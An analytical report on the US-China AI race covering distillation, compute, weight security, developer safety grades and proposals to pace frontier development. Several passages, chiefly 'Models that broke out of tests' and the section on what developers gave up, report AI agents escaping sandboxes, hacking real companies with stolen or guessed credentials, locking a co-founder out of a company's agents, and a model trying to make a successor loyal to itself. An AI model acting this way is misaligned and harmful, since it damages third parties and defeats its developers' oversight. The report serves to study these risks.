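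RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identified 38 distinct ways an attacker might obtain a model's weights. It proposed five levels of security, each designed for more capable attackers than the last. The highest is intended to withstand most of the operations that the most capable states treat as priorities. Protection at that level is expensive and inconvenient, so a company that adopts it works more slowly in return for a more secure lead. Even that level does not prevent distillation, which requires only access to a model's responses.

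A thief who stole the leader's weights would still need chips to run the model. With a sixteenth of the leader's compute, the thief could run only about a sixteenth as many copies.

### The lag without fast following

In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances. ChinaTalk calculated the larger gap by adding Epoch AI's average lag of seven months to the roughly six and a half months that the Institute for Progress estimates China recovers through distillation, for a total of 13.5 months. The institute's figure is half of the 13-month lead it expects from compute alone.

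ChinaTalk believes the true figure is higher. It would add two months to the lag because American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release finished models, and that alone would raise the total to 15.5 months. It also suspects that the other ways of learning from the leader add something to the six and a half months from distillation.

The estimate for distillation is the weakest part of the institute's calculation. It treats distillation as equivalent to having four times the compute, based on scarce evidence such as the R1 experiments, which show what smaller models can learn from a larger one on a few tests. Each doubling of compute is equivalent to 3.25 months, so if the benefit were only twofold, the lag without distillation would be about ten months. An eightfold benefit would be equivalent to 9.75 months, and the lag would be nearly 17. Epoch AI's description of the benefit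 as "several-fold" is compatible with most of that range.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft independently estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article that quotes him puts the present gap at three to six months, so it could grow to almost six to 12 months. If Parrack's figure for individual companies is right, rather than the higher 16-to-one ratio, Chinese developers' shortage of compute explains less than half of a 13-month lag, and some other disadvantage would have to explain the rest.

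### How much comes from Chinese research

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan testified to Congress that the distillation campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" China's progress, and pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urged policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

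The two sides of this disagreement are partly answering different questions. Chinese research could account for most of what Chinese models can do even if copying accounts for most of the difference between a 13-month lag and a seven-month one. A developer needs capable researchers and a strong model of its own before distillation helps much. But talent explains why the lag is shorter than expected from compute only if Chinese researchers achieve more with each chip than American researchers do. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both doubt this, because American companies can run more experiments and probably employ the best researchers. Scarce compute could still lead Chinese companies to try risky, efficient methods that a richer company would not bother with.

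The new defences against distillation offer a test of how much Chinese developers gain from copying. If copying shortens their lag by six months, the lag should grow as they lose access to new responses, though this may take a while because they can keep using the ones they have already collected. If Moonshot is right that its progress came from its own architecture, its next model should be nearly as close to the frontier as Kimi K3 was. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. The United States restricted Chinese access to rented chips at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused a delay.

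### Why copying does not put a follower in front

A follower that depends on copying has less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose the leader gains L points a year on some capability index and the follower's own research gains it F points. Suppose copying also closes a share s of the remaining gap each year. The gap stops changing when the follower's total gain equals the leader's, which happens at

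gap = (L − F)/s.

If the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower's own research gains 10, and s is 0.6, the gap settles at 8.3 points, or 6.7 months of the leader's progress. Doubling s halves the gap, but no amount of copying eliminates it. The follower takes the lead only if its own research gains more points a year than the leader does. In this illustrative example, a developer could work very hard to catch up and still remain about seven months behind for years.

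ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has reportedly drawn the same conclusion. He banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make it hard to surpass Claude. The Information gave another motive, to avoid angering the White House. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it kept imitating instead of doing original work.

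Fast following can nevertheless make overtaking easier. It saves money that a follower can spend on original research, and a follower that is close behind needs a smaller breakthrough to take the lead. The follower would still have to keep the breakthrough secret long enough that the former leader could not copy it.

More compute would also raise F. AI Futures Project argues that China could catch up or take the lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States does. It estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. RAND put China's share of total capacity at 12 per cent in 2025, so one project with all of it would have been comparable to the largest American companies. To create such a project, the Chinese government would have to take chips from other companies and uses. The leader might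 also lower L by slowing down, although that would leave the follower with less to copy.

Copying would become more dangerous to the leader if it gave a follower a system that could do AI research. AI Under Heaven suggests that China might then never need to copy the United States again. Such a system would sharply speed up the follower, but it would do the same for any leader already using one, and a leader with more chips could run more copies. A careful leader would be most exposed if it had such a system but was holding back from using it at full speed.

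## How careful the leading developers are

If a plan depends on the leading developer being careful, people need some way to tell whether it is. Outsiders can look at what a developer promises, how independent experts grade it, what it spends on safety, what it does when safety requires sacrifices, and how often its models do things nobody authorised.

When a company publishes its policy, outsiders can see what should make the company stop and notice if it changes those conditions, but they can't be sure it will comply. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its own policy alongside it. A regulator may therefore be reading a different document from the one that guides the company's decisions.

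Graders assess every company on the same questions, which makes omissions easy to spot. But they rely mostly on what companies disclose, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly.

How a company divides its staff and chips would be better evidence of how careful it is, since it can't use the same ones for two things, but few companies publish this. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026. That is a sacrifice, though its size depends on how many engineers Anthropic has. Some safety work also pays for itself, because customers prefer a model that reliably follows instructions.

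How a developer acts when safety requires a sacrifice is the most direct evidence of its caution, but the size of the sacrifice is hard to establish. A company might delay a model because it is short of chips, or because an accident has exposed it to lawsuits.

An incident proves that some precaution failed, but the number of known incidents is weaker evidence of how careful a company is, because it also depends on how thoroughly the company searches its records and whether it publishes what it finds.

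### What the graders found

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent each company a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven experts graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. The panel included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, a co-author of two of the race models described earlier.

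No company did better than a C+. Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed.

SaferAI, another non-profit, rates how well companies identify and manage risks. In 2025 it judged every company's risk management "weak" or worse, and gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind lower scores than it had in October 2024. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google had done some good safety research but made few solid commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly scored 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance.

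The table sets both ratings beside the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, existential safety | SaferAI, 2025 | Best capability score, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 35% | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 33% | About 162 |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 157 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 20% | About 154 |
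| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 22% | About 154 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 18% | About 154 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Not graded | About 154 |

The two companies with the best grades also had the most capable models, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes careful developers will lead. The pattern does not hold below them. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had models of about the same strength, but their grades ranged from C to F. The institute did not grade Moonshot, which was third in capability.

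The companies with the best safety grades are also in the lead, which suggests that a company can take the precautions that earn a C+ without losing its lead. This doesn't show that caution helps a company to lead, because a successful company can afford safety teams, outside testers and long reports, and one whose models can do dangerous things has more reason to pay for them.

The two ratings have the same companies in first and second place, but SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute put Meta well behind. The ratings are also not fully independent, because the institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, although its own panel assigns the scores.

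### What the grades leave out

Existential safety, the domain most directly relevant to human-level AI, covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Both Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had "no explicit safety strategy", and graded them above the others mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. Anthropic leads overall because of other domains, such as governance, where it got a B and OpenAI a C. One reviewer thought the companies differ only marginally on the largest risks.

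The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a strong safety culture. It does not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it, and this is a serious gap for any plan that depends on keeping a lead. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

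Some of the marking choices are contestable. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a company could be careful without supporting a ban. Reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute keeps their individual marks confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers behind a C agreed or differed widely.

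The evidence also ends just before the most revealing events of 2026. In July and August, developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems, and over the rest of the year some developers stopped or delayed work.

### Weaker promises

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that pledge with one to pause alone only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. One of the institute's reviewers said this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

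Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if competitors don't apply comparable ones, and its leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Reviewers found that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had also backed away from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also abandoned earlier bans on military uses of their technology.

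A company can reasonably argue for making its pause conditional on others pausing too. Roger Dearnaley illustrated this argument with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose a company thinks things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The weakness of the argument is that every company can believe this about itself, and outsiders have little reason to accept a company's estimate of its own trustworthiness.

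*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that the leader will take more precautions only when its lead is large, and a policy of this kind makes that a company rule. The typical lead over the nearest rival is about three and a half months. If Anthropic considers that too short to be significant, its commitment to pause will seldom apply.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal required several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No developer offered to stop first, and the proposals left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

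OpenAI became somewhat more specific at the end of November. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested requiring companies to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between developers. Outsiders also cannot check the figures OpenAI has published about its own models. The proposal does not settle how the requirement would be enforced.

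### What developers gave up in 2026

Some developers nevertheless did more than these policies required. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The loss was mainly commercial, since Anthropic's staff could still use the model and the company's research did not necessarily slow.

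Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models. This is clear evidence that it will give up revenue on principle, but the dispute was about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if it suspected that a model was misaligned.

OpenAI twice paused training after accidents. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test software. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the reinforcement learning that prepares models for deployment. In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. One of the incidents that led to this decision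 involved an agent that got access to a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI said the suspension had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had acted without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. thezvi quotes a user who said an agent running on the new model had taken over his company's group of agents and locked out his co-founder. A single anecdote can't show whether the new model is safer than the one OpenAI shelved.

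Stopping training after an accident is weaker evidence of caution than stopping before one, because an accident also brings pressure from customers, regulators and victims. It is still some evidence, since a less careful company could have patched the immediate problem and kept training.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to make the model's weights more secure and to improve its alignment. Anthropic says no accident prompted this delay, its most recent one. Amodei argued that the industry needs to slow down enough to steer safely, but that a complete pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

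The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic used its training delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said he would extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

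Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. However, Anthropic had told prospective investors on 26 October that it was delaying a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risks, so the company probably did postpone something. Employees might also expose a fake delay. Of the nine graded companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy.

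The size of the sacrifice is easier to dispute. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, although he thought the model behind it gave a slightly low figure. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while pretraining is delayed. The estimate does not include the benefit of better security, one of the main reasons for the delay.

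Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule aimed at automated AI research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable, though alignment and security work is exempt. This restriction is the most relevant to a compounding lead because, unlike holding back a public release, it limits what a company does with a powerful model in private. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic followed the rule throughout the rapid progress he expects, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

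The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the 14-day rule hopelessly inadequate. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI was improving itself. The rule would add at most 14 days for each generation, or 84 days in total. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

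Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Acting alone, Anthropic has accepted between a sixth and a quarter of that delay. Gan's model predicts that a developer acting alone will accept a shorter delay than it would want for everyone.

Critics also question the motive. Fudan University describes Anthropic's initiative as part of a long effort to build a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The company listed its shares on 19 November, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that they rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they evidently didn't see it as a disaster. A company can profit from a reputation for caution and still be careful,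 as long as it gives something up to earn that reputation.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google showed less sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Frequent releases don't rule out thorough testing, and Google has extended its safety framework to cover misalignment and the use of models inside the company. But reviewers could not tell which body at Google, if any, could halt a deployment unless its executives agreed.

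Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's index after it published a fuller framework and offered rewards to outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Reviewers marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which might discourage employees from reporting problems and so make a broken promise harder to detect.

xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and for the first time did not answer the questionnaire. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The company does have a published framework with risk thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment. Having a framework is therefore a poor test of caution by itself.

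### Models that broke out of tests

The two companies with the best grades have not avoided serious failures. KTVU lists intrusions by models from four American developers:

- OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers.
- Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.
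- Meta's Muse hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a security test gave it access to the internet.
- Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository.

The failures were more alike than the ways they came to light. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI attributed it to its own systems. Anthropic found its cases by searching its records. Google disclosed the May intrusions in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them. None of the listed incidents involves xAI or a Chinese developer, but a company that runs fewer tests or reviews them less closely would have fewer incidents to report.

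OpenAI and Anthropic both added sensible precautions, but they did so after their models had attacked real organisations. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent escape attempts, and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

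A sincere company may also lack the skill to control what it builds. A careful developer gives up speed, but it may spend the extra time on the wrong precautions. A model may also be dangerous before its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished some of their work on a model only after the company's staff had used it widely.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which could let the evaluators see such problems earlier. thezvi thinks neither company has fully kept this promise, because protecting trade secrets makes such access awkward and expensive. The cuts Anthropic made to METR's published report support his view.

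### The same evidence for Chinese developers

Chinese companies score lower on average. The Future of Life Institute gave 0.88 to Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), 0.87 to Alibaba Cloud and 0.47 to DeepSeek. None of the three has published a safety framework, but they gained credit in that domain for signing voluntary commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. An older list in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes 12 developers with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese.

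Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, and reviewers credited it with some safety research and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. Alibaba got a C− for current harms, ahead of Meta and xAI, partly because it was unusually open about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. Reviewers also thought Alibaba had responded properly after one of its agents acted without permission.

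Chinese law also requires some things that American companies do voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that binding rules on content labels and incident reporting, along with voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western ones on some indicators. Reviewers for the 2026 edition discounted this because they could learn little about what a company would choose to do from its compliance with government guidance. Who insisted on a precaution may not matter for preventing a disaster, but labels on AI-generated content don't stop a misaligned system.

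CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, sent plainly malicious requests to DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from May 2025, using a common jailbreak (a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards). The model complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, cites this result in its case that democracies should lead in AI, and adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025.

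When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out cyber attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do, so the result does not show whose safeguards are better. The public versions of the American models keep their safeguards on. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone can remove any safeguards it has.

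A developer could be good at training models to refuse harmful requests but bad at preventing misalignment, or the reverse. Still, how a company's models handle harmful requests shows whether it will accept some inconvenience to reduce harm, and on that evidence DeepSeek and Moonshot look less careful than Anthropic or OpenAI. Developers behind the leaders have also had fewer occasions to show restraint. OpenAI and Anthropic held back models that were better at hacking than Moonshot's Kimi K3, so nobody knows what Moonshot would do with a model that capable.

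### Whether American means careful

On the institute's scores, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, so a randomly chosen American developer would probably be more careful than a randomly chosen Chinese one. But the gap between the best and worst American companies is 2.01 points, about twice the gap between the national averages, and xAI scored lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba. If an American company reaches human-level AI first, how careful it is could depend on which company it is, such as Anthropic or xAI.

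Being based in a democracy is no better as a sign that a developer is careful. Mistral, from France, scored 0.33, the lowest of the nine, even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI laws. Mistral is also missing from METR's list of companies with a published safety policy, which includes G42, from the United Arab Emirates.

Anthropic's case for a democratic lead rests largely on the fear that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. Someone could accept that argument and still doubt that American developers will build aligned systems. Amodei combines the two concerns. He writes that the purpose of Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, not to rush to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He also says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. He concedes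 that the example works better if Anthropic is at the front of the race, and that being there speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic argues that a longer American lead would leave more room for safety, because if Chinese developers are close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions. Events in 2026 support this only in part. American companies weakened their promises to pause while they were six or seven months ahead of China. Their nearest rivals were other American companies, which were about half as far behind as China, and a longer lead over China would not have changed that.

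## What slowing down would cost the leader

A developer that slows down to make its systems safer gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that American companies can therefore slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones, because beyond that, Chinese projects that had kept going would pull ahead. Qian quotes his conclusion that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down.

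Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one. Independent evaluators inside each company would confirm that they had done so.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on extra time making AI safer. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger models. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they slowed down and spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities.

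The case against slowing down also requires a Chinese lead to be worse than a faster American advance. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's two reasons for thinking it would be: Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and even if they avoided a disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily. The first reason depends on American developers being more careful. Their safety grades support this on average, but not for every company.

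Amodei also assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down if American ones did, and that democracies can protect their lead without going faster. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he wants tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies already lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering that lead.

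Amodei would like an extra year or two, but he wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker reports. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a slowdown within democracies could delay dangerous capabilities by a year at most. Any further delay would have to come from a longer lead or from an agreement with China, which is the last of the three steps in his plan.

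The leader can slow down by even six months and stay first only if a law or an agreement slows every leading American company. The nearest American rival is typically about three and a half months behind, so a company that slows down alone will lose first place long before a Chinese developer catches up.

### Whether a month of slowing costs a month of lead

A leader that runs at half speed loses half a month of progress each month. If the follower kept its old pace, a seven-month lead would last 14 months.

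ChinaTalk argues that if American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would too, because much of their progress comes from following American companies. If that is right, the United States could regulate its own developers without waiting for a global agreement. *America First*, by mtslive, points out that calls for such an agreement rest on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

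The example in the section on fast following shows how much this could matter. The leader there gains 15 points a year on a capability index. The follower gains 10 from its own research, and copying closes 60 per cent of the remaining gap each year. If the leader's pace is L and the gap is G, the gap changes at a yearly rate of

L − 10 − 0.6G.

While the leader moves at full speed, the gap stays at 8.3 points, or 6.7 months. The table shows what happens if the leader then slows down, both with this follower and with one that gains 15 points a year whatever the leader does.

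| Leader's new pace | Follower that relies partly on copying | Follower with a fixed pace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | Gap shrinks towards 3.3 points and stays there | Catches up in 33 months |
| 7.5 points a year | Catches up in 22 months | Catches up in 13 months |
| Complete halt | Catches up in 8 months | Catches up in 7 months |

The leader loses much less of its lead from a moderate slowdown if the follower relies partly on copying. It can stay at a reduced pace indefinitely without being overtaken, as long as that pace is faster than the follower could manage through its own research. But if the leader halts completely, the follower's reliance on copying gives the leader only about six extra weeks, because the follower can still learn from everything the leader has already released.

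AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates a larger effect. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation and American algorithms. Starting with the same 6.7-month gap, the formula above gives a year if the follower's own research supplies only about a quarter of its progress, a share nobody has measured.

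### Limits on compute and automated research

ChinaTalk examines two ways of slowing down. In the first, the government restricts what companies can use to improve their models, for example by limiting research compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of its compute delays a developer less than it might seem. By the Institute for Progress's figures, halving a developer's compute sets it back about three and a quarter months. If American companies halved their research compute and nothing else changed, they would keep about half of their present lead. If they also stopped competitors from distilling their models, their lead would grow to nearly ten months despite the cut.

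Severe limits could erase the whole lead. AI Futures Project suggests that once AI can fully automate programming, each company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves 5 per cent for improving capabilities, but the group assumes the safety work would contribute as much as another 5 per cent, making the effective total 10 per cent. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025. Going from 50 to 10 per cent is a fivefold cut, which would set the company back about seven and a half months on the same scale, more than the present lead. The comparison is rough, because some of OpenAI's research was already on safety and a lasting cut would also slow the discovery of better methods.

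Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks America's lead in compute matters more than its few months' lead in research, which the debate usually focuses on. He estimates that China would take several years to match America's compute. Slowing down need not reduce that lead, because companies would keep their chips and use more of them for customers, safety and security.

Parrack also expects an American company to be able to slow down and still keep up in research. The leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, so it could match that company's research budget with 29 per cent of its own compute. With 57 per cent it would have twice the budget, which he thinks would be enough to extend its lead.

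This comparison is between two developers at equal capability and leaves out copying. If a Chinese company had the same research budget as the leader and could also copy it, the company would gradually close the gap. To keep its lead, the leader would have to spend more than its rival, though still much less than its full budget.

Parrack adds that pacing might cause no overall delay if it prevented accidents. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months by October 2026. We can only guess how much of that time a steadier pace would have saved, since careful companies also have failed training runs.

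### What could undo the compute advantage

Parrack raises three objections to his own case. The first is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. A single national project, already comparable to the largest American companies, could outspend all those that kept to a strict cap. Washington could respond by raising the cap or letting American companies combine their efforts, but only if it detected the project in time.

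Another objection is that export controls might fail during the slowdown. If China obtained enough chips to reduce a nine-to-one disadvantage to four to one, its expected lag would fall by nearly four months, more than American companies would lose by halving their own research compute. Failed controls would narrow the lead even without a slowdown, so this is partly an argument for better enforcement. But a longer slowdown requires the controls to hold for longer and gives Chinese chipmakers more time to catch up.

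The United States might also accidentally lose its lead to China. Parrack's figures suggest that an American company could recover from a small mistake. It would do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese rival, so it could make up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. That assumes China does not use its time in the lead to automate research, attack American developers or deploy something dangerous.

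### Holding back finished models

ChinaTalk's second case is a rule that makes companies wait longer before releasing a model so they can test it, while development inside the company continues at the same speed. ChinaTalk does not count this as pacing, but thinks American regulation is heading this way.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it immediately. A Chinese company matches it seven months later, in August. Without anything to copy, the Chinese company would have needed 13 months, so following the leader saves it six. Now suppose the American company holds the model back until July. If all of the six-month saving depends on access to the released model, the Chinese company will not match it until the following February, still seven months after the release.

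The result changes if some of the saving comes from other sources, such as published research, staff, second-hand training data or theft.

| Share of the six-month saving that depends on the release | Chinese company matches the model | Months after release | Months after the American company finished it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | February | 7 | 13 |
| Half | November | 4 | 10 |
| None | August | 1 | 7 |

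So the gap between released models can stay the same or almost vanish. The last column matters more for a safety plan, because it shows how long the leader has a better model than anyone else. In this example, that lead never falls below the original seven months, and it grows if the follower relies on the leader's releases. ChinaTalk also expects delays to maintain the true gap and perhaps widen it.

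Delaying a release therefore reduces a company's lead only slightly, but it does little about dangers inside the company. Agents can escape during training or testing, before any release, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose targets this internal use. Delays also reduce the revenue that companies use to buy compute, although ChinaTalk doubts that all the lost sales would go to Chinese developers.

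The delay has to apply to every strong American model. If only one careful company withheld its best model, it would lose customers to American rivals, and Chinese developers could keep learning from those rivals' products.

### A follower that no longer needs the leader

All of these calculations depend on Chinese developers still needing American models, chips or ideas when the slowdown begins. Some evidence from late 2026 suggests they still needed them then. One of The Business Times' sources said Moonshot's successor to July's Kimi K3 might not appear until around the middle of 2027, and that computing capacity in China could not replace what the company would lose if it could no longer rent chips overseas.

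That source was describing dependence on American chips, which would continue even if Moonshot stopped copying American models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that less distillation delays the upgrades companies make by training an existing model further, while less compute delays the large pretraining runs that new flagships need. Slower American progress would give followers less to copy, but would not by itself take away any chips.

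Pressure also gives Chinese companies a reason to become independent. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and is trying to rent more compute in Europe. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's platform to Huawei's. In November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design lets it perform like models three or four times larger. If that is true, the design makes up for some of the compute Zhipu lacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told Lin that 2027 would be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

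A slowdown could still lengthen the lead if theft is the main danger. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so a race to superhuman AI could end with China stealing it almost immediately. Companies that slowed down while they improved their security might have a larger lead when it mattered most. This depends on the improvements arriving in time, because a company that holds a powerful model behind weak security for an extra six months gives thieves six more months to steal it.

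### How much lead is enough

How much time a leader needs depends on how much safety work it has to do. AI Futures Project tried to estimate what the United States could achieve alone by limiting the risk each company may run, without losing its lead over China.

Under this proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk of catastrophe from a company's operations over some future period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to keep its average below a limit. Companies would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that their precautions are good enough. If a company caught its model trying to make a successor loyal to itself, for example, the limit would push the company to withdraw that model instead of just training the next one more slowly.

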